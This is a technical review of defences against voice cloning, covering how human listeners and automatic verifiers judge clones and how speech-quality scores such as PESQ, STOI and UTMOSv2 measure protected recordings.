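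Software and people will both reject an unintelligible clone, and the score is most reliable when the clone is clean. Moderately damaged clones are more worrying, because they can have enough hiss or distortion to fall below a verifier's threshold while the owner's voice is still recognisable. One way to look for such clones would be to take clones that pass before protection, add the kind of damage that a defence causes without changing the speaker, and test them on both a verifier and listeners. If the verifier rejected clones that listeners still recognised as the owner, that would confirm that damage alone can cause the disagreement.

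### Four combinations of verdicts

The verdict of a verifier and the verdict of listeners on a clone can combine in four ways, with different victims:

| | Listeners hear the owner | Listeners hear someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | The defence has failed completely. The clone can deceive relatives and colleagues and can open accounts that use voice login. | The speaker and the bank can lose money through voice login. The clone doesn't convince people. |
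| Verifier rejects | Relatives and colleagues can lose money or give away secrets, and the speaker can appear to say things they never said. Voice login is safe. | The clone harms nobody by passing for the speaker. |

A machine-only evaluation shows which row a clone falls in, but not which column. In the top row, where the verifier accepts the clone, any mistake is on the cautious side, because the evaluation records a failed defence even if nobody would believe the clone. This happened with the few AntiFake clones that passed a verifier but sounded wrong to listeners. It could also happen with clones that have the right timbre but the wrong rhythm or accent.

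A machine-only evaluation can't distinguish the bottom left cell from the rest of the bottom row, because it counts every clone in that row as a success. The cell would include moderately damaged clones, and near misses that a verifier treats as strangers because it wasn't trained to grade likeness. AntiFake probably has few clones in this cell, given how different its clones sounded to listeners. For a defence without a listening test, such as *Silence-the-Mimic*, the number is unknown. Scores and listeners generally agree, so it's unlikely that most of the rejected clones still sound like their owners, but a rejection rate of 96% doesn't rule out that some of them would convince a relative.

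## What makes a cloned voice fool a person?

Someone who falls for a voice clone has usually judged both that the speaker is the person they know (identity) and that the speaker is a real human (realness). A similarity score relates only to identity. AntiFake aims for clones that speak fluently but sound like someone else, which should fail on identity and pass on realness. A clone with the real person's timbre but a robotic delivery may pass on identity and fail on realness. Either failure can save the victim, but many people on the phone never stop to judge realness.

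### The same clones under two questions

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested judgements of identity and realness on separate groups of listeners. They cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, using each speaker's answers to two prompts. In the identity study, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and said whether the same person had spoken both. Nobody told them that some voices might be synthetic. In the realness study, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated.

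The median listener answered "same person" for 100% of pairs of real clips from one speaker, 83% of pairs of a speaker and their clone, and 11% of pairs of similar-sounding strangers. The clones were much less convincing as real speech. Listeners judged them real only 39% of the time, though they judged genuine voices real only 67% of the time.

A clone that has to pass both tests will succeed less often than either figure suggests. Barrington and colleagues put the overall "same person" rate for clones at about 80%. If 80% of clones pass on identity and 39% on realness, the share that passes both must lie between

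0.80 + 0.39 − 1 = 0.19

and 0.39. The range is wide because no listener answered both questions about the same clip.

However, the 39% comes from people who were listening for AI. The listeners in the identity study had no reason to, which makes them more like someone answering the phone. If that person assumes the speaker is human, only identity matters, and the relevant figure is closer to 80%.

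That 80% is higher than the 59% that Tang and Groh found for clones in VIPBench. The recordings probably explain much of the gap. Barrington and colleagues took each speaker's clips from a single collection recorded through the same web application, so the room and microphone often matched. VIPBench mostly paired different recordings of public figures, and listeners often failed to match even the genuine recordings.

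Identity and realness also affect each other. In *Finding the Human Voice in AI*, Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025) had 28 British listeners rate naturalness and 27 others rate similarity to a reference speaker, both from 0 to 100. Clones from ElevenLabs did not differ significantly from human speech on either scale, while those from StyleTTS-2 and XTTS-v2 scored lower on both. The researchers also reduced the pitch variation in the real recordings to 30% of the original. Listeners rated these versions as less natural and also less like the speaker, although the speaker had produced every word. Flattening the pitch lowered similarity ratings about as much as cloning with StyleTTS-2 or XTTS-v2 did.

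So a defence that damages a clone's delivery can also make it sound less like the speaker. The evidence is thin, since it covers only three speakers, and listeners had a reference clip for comparison. But it gives some support to defences such as VoiceCloak, which target the clone's quality as well as its voice.

### Can people hear that a voice is synthetic?

The share of fakes that listeners catch is a poor measure on its own, because a listener who calls everything fake catches all of them. Researchers therefore often use a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

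d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of real voices that listeners call human, and F is the share of synthetic voices they call human. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means listeners can't tell real voices from synthetic ones, however suspicious they are.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 50 listeners each. They compared 40 human voices with ElevenLabs clones of the same speakers, with generic ElevenLabs voices that imitate nobody, and with both together. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller, 2026) reports 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online game, covering 138 synthesis systems, and compares them with results from 2021. The d′ values below are calculated from the published averages, so they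 differ slightly from values averaged over individual listeners.

| Experiment | Synthetic voices called human | Real voices called human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 39% | 67% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 58% | 62% | 0.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones (generic voices also present) | 70% | 72% | 0.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices | 41% | 81% | 1.1 |
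| Müller, 2021 baseline | 27% | 73% | 1.2 |
| Müller, 2026 study | 29% | 64% | 0.9 |

Listeners in the experiments by Lavan and colleagues could barely distinguish a clone from a person, but the conditions favoured the clones. The team made each clone from about four minutes of speech, regenerated any clip with obvious faults, and removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, including the human ones. A careful attacker would do roughly the same to a clone, but a real person's speech on a phone call keeps its breaths and background noise. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, the six clips that every listener classified correctly were all real, and they had audible background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations.

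Whether listeners think a voice is human also depends on the other voices they hear. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 human recordings throughout, but listeners called them human 81% of the time alongside generic voices, 62% alongside clones and 72% alongside both. A realness rate from one experiment is therefore not a fixed property of a clone.

Müller concludes that people have become more distrustful of real speech, not worse at hearing the flaws of synthetic speech. The figures suggest that both happened. Greater suspicion alone would also have led listeners to catch more fakes. At the 2021 value of d′, listeners who accept only 64% of real voices should catch about 80% of fakes, but they caught 71%. The newer fakes were evidently harder to tell from real speech, and greater suspicion hid the change. Listeners did worst on commercial systems, with an accuracy of 61%.

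Older results look more reassuring but are out of date. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) reported that listeners were right roughly 70% of the time. The study used one English and one Chinese speaker, and systems that Barrington and colleagues do not consider state of the art even for their time. In *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025) found 59% accuracy among 54 native speakers of Spanish or Japanese, who did better in their own language.

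People may also sense that something is wrong without concluding that the voice is fake. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 listeners to mark any part of a clip that sounded artificial. The listeners marked only 8% of the speech in fully synthetic clips, yet rated the quality of these clips more than a point lower than authentic ones on a five-point scale. Erscoi and Kinnunen infer that an attacker could persuade someone who feels that something is "off", though they did not test whether anyone would comply with a request. If they are right, defences that rely on making clones sound bad may not protect people.

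By that study's scoring, listeners found something suspicious in all five fully synthetic clips and in only one of the five authentic ones. They never identified a fully synthetic clip, but this result is weaker than it sounds because a clip counted as identified only if their combined marks covered more than 70% of it.

### Strangers, friends and parents

Nearly all these listeners were judging strangers' voices. Recognising a familiar voice from memory seems to be a partly separate ability. *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information* describes evidence from patients with brain lesions, some of whom had trouble telling unfamiliar voices apart but could still recognise familiar ones, while others had the opposite problem.

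A person's voice changes with mood, audience and setting. Strangers don't know how much change to expect, so they tend to hear two recordings of the same speaker as two people. Njie, Lavan and McGettigan (2022), in *Talker and accent familiarity yield advantages for voice identity perception*, had people sort clips from the television series *Derry Girls* by speaker. Those who knew the show did better, and knowing the characters helped more than knowing the Northern Irish accent. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) found that brain responses to different clips of one voice varied more when the listener knew the speaker personally than when the listener had learned the voice in a laboratory, which suggests that people have a more detailed mental picture of a voice they know personally.

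This makes it hard to say whether a test with strangers will overstate or understate a defence's protection. A mother may notice pauses that her daughter would never make, which a stranger could not know. But she may also recognise her daughter's voice through hiss, distortion or crying that would make a stranger hear a different person. In that case, a low same-speaker response rate among strangers would overstate the protection, which is the more dangerous error.

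Few experiments have played clones to people who know the speaker. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 participants rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. Strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy, competent and attractive than the recordings. People who knew the voices rated the clones the same as the recordings or lower on these traits, and gave higher ratings to clones that they thought were a good likeness. A poor likeness seems to make friends trust a clone somewhat less. But the participants were rating impressions, and a listener may find a voice slightly less trustworthy and still believe it belongs to the person they know.

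Knowing a speaker does not guarantee that a listener will detect a clone of their voice. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, review 12 earlier studies, one of which used a clone of a university professor whom the participants knew. They correctly identified the cloned voice only 37% of the time. It is hard to generalise from one professor, and students know a lecturer less well than a parent knows a child.

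### From the laboratory to the phone call

The victim of a phone scam can compare the caller's voice only with their memory of the real person's voice, and the quality of that memory depends on how well they know the person. Someone who has met a lawyer twice may remember little of the lawyer's voice. Someone who has never heard a particular bank official speak can't recognise that official by ear, so any convincing human voice could fool them, and protecting the official's recordings would make no difference.

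The telephone removes further information because traditional lines carry only a limited band of frequencies. *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices* cites several studies in which filtering or shifting the acoustic cues made familiar voices harder to recognise. Longer recordings helped people recognise famous voices, so anyone who hears only a few seconds is at a disadvantage. Experts struggle with such material too, and *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* lists short recordings, background noise and transmission among the main difficulties of forensic work.

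A phone line could make a clone of a protected recording more or less convincing. It may remove details that still identify the voice's owner, or it may remove the artefacts that would have exposed the clone. Listeners can also attribute any remaining distortion to the line. No published experiment appears to have played people clones of protected recordings over a phone line. Gohsen and colleagues, for example, played lossless audio through laptop speakers.

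Urgency has had a little more attention. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, wrote four scam scripts and had human speakers and generic AI voices deliver each one both calmly and urgently. Twenty-two listeners heard all 16 clips. Their reported accuracy was 37.5%, but this counts "unsure" as a wrong answer, and d′ was about zero, which means they could barely tell human from AI voices, if at all. "Human" was the most common answer for all four urgent AI clips and for only two of the four calm ones. With only eight AI clips and two synthetic voices, this difference could easily be chance. The study also tested urgency only in the speaker's voice, since the listeners themselves had nothing to fear.

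Many listeners said they took pauses, stumbles and filler words as signs of a human speaker, and some distrusted voices that were too smooth. Some heard abrupt changes of pace as human error, and others heard them as a software glitch. A defence that makes a clone stumble might therefore make it more convincing to some people.

Distraction made little difference in the one experiment that isolated it. Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people judge clones of newsreaders, either with full attention or while watching for a sequence of digits on a screen. Accuracy was 68% with full attention and 66% with the digit task, which was not a significant difference. It was 75% when the same people watched related news footage. But most participants found the digit task no harder than listening alone, so the result is weak evidence of how well a parent would judge a voice after just hearing that a child is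 in danger.

Expectation probably matters more, although the experiments haven't shown it. Erscoi and Kinnunen warned some listeners about a malicious actor, showed them pleasant or unpleasant pictures, and labelled half the clips as coming from a verified source. None of these had a reliable overall effect on detection. However, all the listeners were looking for fakes, unlike a scam victim, and Erscoi and Kinnunen suggest that this weakened the cues.

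A simple calculation shows why expectation could be so powerful. By Bayes' rule, a listener's odds that the caller is their daughter should be

odds after hearing the voice = odds before × (probability of this sound from the daughter / probability of this sound from someone else)

Suppose a call comes from the daughter's number, so that the odds that it is her are 99 to 1 before the caller speaks. The voice then sounds wrong, in a way that is five times as likely if the caller is someone else. The odds fall to about 20 to 1, and the listener should still be 95% sure that it is her. If the call had come from an unknown number with even odds, the same voice would have left only a 17% chance. These numbers are invented, and people don't calculate like this, but a clone that sounds unconvincing in a laboratory may be good enough when the rest of the story fits.

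The experiment closest to a real scam combined several of these conditions. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes simulated scam calls involving seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a cloned familiar voice and a trusted caller ID. The combination was highly persuasive, and participants thought it would work especially well for family emergencies. The best defence they suggested was a family codeword. Seven pairs are too few to give a reliable success rate, and because the voice and caller ID were used together, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

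### What a defence has to change

For a listener who knows the speaker, the safest outcome is a clone that clearly sounds like someone else. A modest shift in timbre can be put down to a bad line, or to the supposed speaker crying, being ill or whispering, but a change of apparent gender or age is much harder to explain away. The defence therefore has to move the voice beyond the range that a relative would accept from the real person, even when distressed or ill. Neither a verifier's threshold nor a comparison by strangers marks the edge of that range.

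Damaging the clone can also work, but only if it makes the listener refuse the request, not just rate the audio as lower quality. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people went along with scam calls despite voicing suspicion. Garbled words would stop a cloned executive from dictating account details, but they may do little against a kidnapping scam, where the clone may need to contain few words. In the Del Mastro case, according to Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), a man did the talking and played only a short, possibly cloned recording of the daughter's panicked voice.

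A degraded but recognisable clone could probably still fool a listener, at least some of the time. The main reason for doubt is that Bakkouche and colleagues found that unnatural delivery also made real speakers sound less like themselves. Severe damage may therefore destroy the likeness along with the quality, but a frightened parent might well accept a mildly damaged clone. Showing that a defence makes clones sound worse does not show that it would stop the call from working.

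## What do speech quality scores show about a protected recording?

Listeners to a protected podcast are exposed to the perturbation in every episode, even if nobody tries to clone the speaker's voice. Researchers can ask whether people hear the change (audibility), whether it bothers them (annoyance), whether the voice still sounds like a person talking normally (naturalness), whether they can make out the words (intelligibility) and whether they still recognise the speaker (preserved identity). Defence papers mostly answer these questions with automatic scores that engineers developed for other purposes.

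| Measure | What it computes | Range | Needs the original? | Developed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude bound | Largest change to any point of the waveform | 0 upward, lower is better | Yes | Perturbations in general, including images |
| Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) | Power of the speech relative to the perturbation, in decibels (dB) | No fixed limits, higher is better | Yes | Signals of any kind |
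| Mel-cepstral distortion (MCD) | Average difference in tone colour | 0 upward, lower is better | Yes | Synthetic and converted speech |
| PESQ | Predicted quality, from a model of hearing | −0.5 to 4.5, or about 1.0 to 4.6 in its wideband version | Yes | Telephone networks and speech compression |
| STOI | Match between the rises and falls in energy | 0 to 1 in practice | Yes | Noisy speech, before and after noise reduction |
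| NISQA | Predicted quality, with separate scores for noisiness and other faults | 1 to 5 | No | Phone and internet calls |
| DNSMOS | Predicted quality of the speech, the background and the whole | 1 to 5 | No | Noise-suppression software |
| UTMOSv2 | Predicted naturalness | 1 to 5 | No | Synthetic speech |
| Word error rate (WER) | Mistakes in a speech recogniser's transcript | 0% upward, lower is better | No, but it needs the true text | Speech recognisers |

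None of these measures was designed for noise that software has optimised to mislead a neural network.

### The physical size of the change

Digital audio stores a waveform as thousands of numbers per second, usually on a scale from −1 to 1. An amplitude bound limits how much the perturbation can change each number. For SafeSpeech, Zhang and colleagues set the bound at 8/255, or about 0.031 on the audio scale. Writing the bound as a fraction of 255 comes from image research, where a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 255.

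That sounds tiny, but most of a speech waveform is close to zero too. The usual measure of its average level is the root mean square (RMS), which is the square root of the average squared value. The signal-to-noise ratio compares this level for the speech x and the perturbation δ:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(Σx² / Σδ²) = 20 log₁₀(RMS of x / RMS of δ)

If the speech has an RMS of 0.05 and every sample of the perturbation is at the bound, either +0.031 or −0.031, the amplitude ratio is about 1.6 and the SNR is about 4 dB. The speech then has only two and a half times the power of the noise, and any listener would notice the noise. If the speech is louder, with an RMS of 0.2, the same noise gives an SNR of 16 dB.

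Real perturbations usually stay well inside the bound. Zhang and colleagues measured SNRs of about 16 to 18 dB, which for speech with an average level of 0.05 would put the average noise level at a fifth to a quarter of the limit. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how loud the noise is, and it can be a worse guide to quality. *CloneShield* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests the defence it is named after at several bounds. When the bound was loosened from 0.1 to 0.15, the PESQ score of the protected recordings rose from 2.97 to 4.20, but at 0.3 it fell to 2.94. Quality probably didn't fall steadily as the bound loosened because a second stage of the method reshapes the perturbation.

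SNR at least measures the noise that is there, but it treats all noise of equal power alike, wherever it falls. A faint hiss that nobody notices under a loud vowel may be obvious in the pause that follows. A variant called segmental SNR averages the ratio over short stretches, but *Dompteur* (2021), which used it on perturbed speech, describes even this as a rough approximation of what listeners perceive. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) measured its perturbations in decibels relative to the original audio and acknowledged that this might not be a perfect measure of distortion.

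Mel-cepstral distortion looks at tone colour instead. Software summarises each short frame of sound in about 13 numbers, c₁ to c_K, which describe the broad shape of its spectrum. For T frames of the original and the altered recording,

MCD = (1/T) Σₜ √( Σₖ (cₜₖ − c′ₜₖ)² )

Some programs also multiply the result by about 6.1 to express it in decibels, so two papers may report MCD in different units. MCD was designed to measure how far a synthetic voice is from a real one. It registers any shift in tone colour, including one that listeners wouldn't mind.

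### Hiding a perturbation under the speech

A loud sound makes it harder to hear fainter sounds close to it in frequency and time, an effect called auditory masking. MP3 compression uses masking to store less detail where listeners wouldn't notice the loss. A defence can use it to add a perturbation where the speech will cover the added sound.

AntiFake uses a simpler idea, which is that people hear some frequencies better than others. Yu and colleagues take a standard curve showing how strong a tone must be at each frequency to sound equally loud, and convert it into weights between 0 and 1. The penalty for an audible perturbation is

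Σ W(f) · |δ(f)|

where δ(f) is the strength of the perturbation in frequency band f and W(f) is the weight of that band. A level of −20 dB on the curve gives a weight of 1 and a level of 80 dB gives 0, with a straight line in between. In a band where a tone needs only 0 dB, the weight is 0.8. Where it needs 60 dB, the weight is 0.2, so the software can put four times as much noise there for the same penalty.

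The curve describes tones heard on their own, so it doesn't capture how speech masks noise. Yu and colleagues add the SNR to the optimisation to account for masking, since the same noise is less noticeable under louder speech. The SNR is quick to compute, but it is a crude measure of masking because it doesn't depend on whether the noise and the speech share the same frequencies.

*Silence-the-Mimic* models masking directly:

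1. The software divides the recording into overlapping frames of 32 milliseconds and calculates the strength of each frequency in each frame. Each combination of frame and frequency is a bin.
2. A psychoacoustic model estimates a masking threshold for every bin, below which other parts of the speech should hide a sound.
3. Where the speech itself is below the threshold, the protected version may rise as far as the threshold but no further.
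4. Where the speech is above it, and so audible, the protected version may differ from the original by up to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale.
5. After each of 80 rounds of optimisation, the software forces any value outside these limits back to the nearest permitted one.

The fourth step leaves the perturbation not fully masked, even by the model's criterion. The 0.15 limit allows an audible bin to rise by up to 16% if the scale uses natural logarithms of amplitude, or 41% if it uses base 10. A stricter setting would leave the audible bins unchanged, but the main experiments didn't use it.

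Perturbations can stay within the limits and still be audible. For two of the four cloning models, the software also penalised perturbations that changed abruptly from one moment to the next. Without this penalty, the recordings had noticeable artefacts even though the limits were the same. For one of these models, NISQA's predicted quality fell from 3.80 to 2.74. A masking model only approximates average hearing, and it relies on an assumed playback volume that the audience may not use.

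The most useful listening test of masking comes from research on audio adversarial examples, which are recordings with small computed changes that make a speech recogniser output the wrong words. These changes are optimised in much the same way as a protective perturbation, but they target a different network. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) compared clean recordings with recordings altered by two kinds of perturbation. Both kinds were designed to keep working after distortion by a room's acoustics, but only one used a masking threshold.

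| Question to listeners | Clean | Perturbed, with masking | Perturbed, without masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any noise? (share who heard some) | 6% | 83% | 100% |
| Which of the two is the original? (share correct, against clean) | – | 89% | 97% |
| Are the two identical? (share who said no, against clean) | – | 71% | 95% |

In direct comparisons, listeners found the masked version less distorted 91% of the time. But the rates of 83% for masked recordings and 6% for clean ones give a d′ of about 2.5, so people could still easily tell them apart. "Imperceptible" in a paper's title may therefore mean only that the perturbation stays within a computed threshold. A perturbation can be fainter if it doesn't have to work after being played aloud in a room, but protective perturbations have to survive compression and cleaning, so comparing the two seems fair.

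Masking also has a drawback for the defender, because an attacker could filter out the sounds it hides. *Dompteur*, a speech recogniser, discards sounds people can't hear, so anyone trying to fool it has to make audible changes. An attacker could filter a protected recording in the same way before cloning it, and would lose little of the voice.

### Scores that compare a recording with the original

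PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) predicts how listeners would rate a recording's quality. It lines up the altered recording with the original, matches their volume, converts both into an estimate of what a listener would hear, and turns the differences into a score. The standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, ITU-T, set out the method in *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001). The standard covers narrow-band telephone handsets and speech compression, and its benchmark dates from 1999 and 2000.

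ITU-T deleted the PESQ standard and its extensions as out of date on 5 January 2024, and now refers users to P.863 and its companions. Defence papers still report PESQ, including *CloneShield* and *Silence-the-Mimic*. The software computes the same thing as before, so the deletion doesn't make their figures meaningless. More seriously, ratings of phone calls don't show how well PESQ predicts listeners' reactions to an optimised perturbation.

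Changing to P.863 wouldn't solve this. It also compares the recording with the original, and an extension, P.863.2, separates different kinds of fault. According to the scope of one of these standards, listed in GlobalSpec's catalogue, the models count fluctuating noises such as footsteps or beeps as interruptions of the speech, although a person would recognise what they are. The models might misjudge an intermittent perturbation in the same way.

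The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Li and colleagues computed perturbations for the same collection of audiobook recordings against two cloning models:

| Perturbation computed against | SNR | MCD | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | 10.1 dB | 3.10 | 3.90 | 0.976 |
| XTTSv2 | 14.7 dB | 2.43 | 2.50 | 0.955 |

The first set of recordings scores worse on SNR and MCD, but the second scores worse on PESQ and STOI. PESQ is probably a better guide to how the recordings sound, because it models hearing and can allow for noise that the speech covers. This is an inference from how PESQ works, and the study has no separate listener ratings for the two sets to confirm it.

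Short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) is meant to predict how well people understand the words in a recording. It splits the original and protected recordings into frequency bands a third of an octave wide, tracks how the energy in each band rises and falls over stretches of about 0.4 seconds, and correlates the two patterns. Much of the information in speech lies in these rises and falls. The score is the average correlation, so a STOI of 0.95 doesn't mean that people understand 95% of the words.

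Small differences in STOI are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues tested protected recordings against a third cloning model, IndexTTS. Recordings from the Common Voice collection had a STOI of 0.952, and protection raised a speech recogniser's error rate on them from 13.8% to 26.9%. Audiobook recordings had a slightly lower STOI of 0.944, but their error rate rose only from 5.8% to 8.9%. STOI measures the change to the signal, and the same change may matter more in a recording that was already hard to understand.

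A high STOI is also weak evidence in SafeSpeech's favour, because its software raises the STOI of the protected recording while computing the perturbation. Testing a defence with the encoder it attacked has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues sensibly used other measures to judge the result.

### Counting a recogniser's mistakes

The word error rate tests intelligibility by having software transcribe the recording:

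WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the true text. If "please call the bank today" comes out as "please call the tank", the recogniser has replaced one of the five words and left out another, so the WER is 40%. The WER can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough words. The character error rate applies the same formula to letters.

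Speech recognisers also make mistakes on clean speech. Zhang and colleagues measured a word error rate (WER) of 15.8% on genuine, unprotected recordings from one of their two collections, so only an increase above that rate can be due to a perturbation.

Even an increase in word error rate (WER) may not mean that people find the recording harder to understand. E2E-VGuard is designed to make speech recognisers mistranscribe the protected recording, so a high WER is a sign that the defence works but doesn't show whether people can understand the speech. *SirenAttack* (2019) shows how far software and people can differ. Its perturbations made a network misidentify short spoken commands, but listeners recognised 92.0% of the altered clips correctly, against 93.5% of the clean ones, and none of them heard the word the network reported.

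Still, 38.5% of those listeners found the altered clips a little noisy, and another 10.5% found them noisy. Few thought that the noise came from the clips themselves, which *SirenAttack* takes as evidence of stealth. That helps someone trying to hide a command from a listener, but a podcaster's audience would hear the noise wherever they thought it came from. Intelligibility scores can't detect this kind of loss of quality.

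### Neural networks that predict ratings

NISQA, DNSMOS and UTMOSv2 score speech quality from the recording alone. Each is a neural network trained on listeners' ratings and is likely to be most accurate on speech like that in its training data. UTMOSv2 combines a network that analyses speech with one originally built to classify images, which analyses a picture of the spectrum. In a 2024 competition to predict ratings of high-quality synthetic speech, it came first on 7 of 16 measures and second on the other 9. That is good evidence that it can rank speech synthesisers, but it may not be as accurate on protected recordings, which are real speech with computed noise added.

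Small changes to a recording can distort such networks' scores. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) computed perturbations that shifted a network's scores for the speech, the background and overall quality. Training the network on such examples more than halved the shift from new perturbations but didn't eliminate it. Defences don't normally target a quality predictor, so its errors could make a protected recording's scores too high or too low.

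Two outputs of one network can also rank the same defences differently. *Silence-the-Mimic* compares AntiFake with a new method against the cloning model TriAAN-VC. AntiFake's recordings got a slightly higher NISQA score for overall quality, 2.98 against 2.86, but a much lower one for noisiness, 1.91 against 3.54, where higher means cleaner. If the noisiness scores are right, it's odd that the noisier recordings should sound better overall, and the paper has no listening test to show whether they do.

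Both Yu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues treat a score above 3 as relatively good quality, but that threshold isn't very reliable. In *CloneShield*, UTMOSv2 gave 30 unaltered recordings an average of 2.42, with individual scores from 1.31 to 3.32. Zhang and colleagues' protected recordings averaged 3.02 on the same predictor. This difference doesn't show that SafeSpeech's perturbation improves speech, because the recordings come from different collections and the score depends heavily on the room, the microphone and the speaker. The useful measure is the drop in score from the unaltered version of the same recording.

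Three studies have both predicted and human ratings of protected recordings:

| Study | Predictor | Predicted rating | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | NISQA | 3.32 to 3.44 | 3.54, from 24 people |
| Zhang and colleagues | UTMOSv2 | 3.02 | 3.19, from 80 people |
| Li and colleagues | UTMOSv2 | 1.97 (unaltered: 2.42) | 2.80 (unaltered: 3.10), from 60 people |

The apparent close agreement in each of the first two rows rests on a single pair of averages. The scales in the second row also differ, since listeners rated from 0 to 5 and the predictor is meant to imitate ratings from 1 to 5. Converting the listeners' average of 3.19 linearly to the predictor's scale gives 3.55, so the gap is perhaps half a point.

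Only Li and colleagues report how much both ratings dropped. The predictor's fell by 0.45 and the listeners' by 0.30. The listener data are questionable because the paper describes a scale from 1 to 5 but reports an average of 0.20 for clones of protected recordings, which is below the scale's minimum. Either listeners could answer 0 or the paper contains a reporting error. Together, the three studies give some support for using a predictor to detect a large loss of quality, but very little for using it to rank defences a few tenths of a point apart.

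### What different listening tests measure

The mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of N listeners' ratings S₁ to S_N:

MOS = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

A mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of listeners' ratings, usually on a scale where 5 is excellent, 4 good, 3 fair, 2 poor and 1 bad. Listeners rate each recording by itself, much as an audience hears it, so the MOS is suited to measuring overall quality, or naturalness if the question asks about that instead. It is less suited to showing whether a change is audible, because a listener may give a 4 to two recordings that sound noticeably different.

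Side-by-side comparisons are more sensitive. In one version, people hear two recordings and say which is better or whether they differ. The 2022 study of quality predictors gave 35 people 30 pairs, of which 21 contained a perturbed recording and nine were identical. The identical pairs are needed because some people will report a difference that doesn't exist. In an ABX test, listeners hear recordings A and B, then X, which repeats one of them, and say which one it matches. Guessing gives 50%, so a result well above that shows that listeners can hear the difference, though not that it bothers them.

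MUSHRA, short for multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor, is better for that. Listeners compare several versions of a recording and rate each from 0 to 100. One version is the original, unlabelled, and at least one is deliberately poor. A person who rates the hidden original low isn't listening carefully, and the poor version gives everyone a similar idea of what a low score means. *Dompteur* used MUSHRA with six versions of each of six sounds to check whether its perturbations had become audible.

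Listening conditions matter most for claims that nobody can hear a perturbation. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that such claims require a soundproof room and controlled headphones, and that online panels can't support them because researchers can't control participants' hearing or equipment. The paper used an online panel only for the weaker claim that its recordings were plausible. Errors from online panels are likely to favour the defence, since someone with laptop speakers may miss a hiss that is plain on headphones. A result is therefore convincing if an online panel does hear the noise.

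The way a listening test is run can also affect its results. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) asked 25 colleagues and friends of the research team whether recordings contained unusual noise or artefacts. The audio player showed a small picture of each waveform, so some participants may have seen a difference that they couldn't hear. Li and colleagues controlled conditions better, using a quiet recording studio and the same model of headphones for everyone. However, testing with people's own phones and earbuds may be a more realistic way to measure annoyance.

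### Choosing a score for each question

| Question | Most direct evidence | Most useful automatic score | Main risk of the automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audibility | ABX or same-or-different test | Masking model | Noise below the computed threshold may still be audible |
| Annoyance | MUSHRA, or MOS for overall quality | PESQ or P.863, with NISQA as a second opinion | Little testing on optimised noise |
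| Naturalness | MOS with a question about naturalness | UTMOSv2, before and after protection | Scores depend on the original recording |
| Intelligibility | Transcription by people | STOI, with the increase in WER | The perturbation may mislead only the recogniser |
| Preserved identity | Same-or-different-speaker test | None that is reliable | The defence may target speaker embeddings directly |

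SNR and the amplitude bound are left out because they describe the perturbation rather than its effect on a listener. They are still worth reporting because other researchers need them to reproduce a defence at the same strength.

Preserved identity is the hardest quality to score automatically, because a defence such as AntiFake is meant to shift the protected recording's embedding. Zhang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.719 for AntiFake and 0.859 for SafeSpeech. They took the second figure to mean that SafeSpeech hardly alters the voice, but neither figure measures how much of the difference people would hear. They also rightly asked listeners, who judged the speaker to be the same in 98.3% of their answers for SafeSpeech. However, the listeners compared each protected recording with its own original, which has the same words and pauses. Pairing it with a different sentence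 from the same speaker would be a harder and more informative test.

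## What does protection cost legitimate users?

Protected recordings usually sound worse than the originals, and stronger protection tends to make them worse still. Where listeners rated both, protected speech scored 0.3 to about 1.6 points lower on scales that end at 5. People with normal hearing can apparently still make out the words. Much less is known about how protection affects people with hearing loss, users of speech software, and speakers who later want to clone their own voice.

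### Protecting against more cloning systems

AntiFake shows the trade-off most clearly, although the cloning systems in its tests are now old. For each combination of encoders that Yu and colleagues attacked, they also used NISQA to predict the quality of the protected recordings. Averaging their results by the number of encoders gives:

| Encoders attacked | Combinations | Predicted MOS | Clones rejected, averaged over five cloning systems |
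|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 3.79 | 25% |
| Two | 2 | 3.60 | 62% |
| Three | 2 | 3.48 | 88% |
| Four | 1 | 3.37 | 99% |

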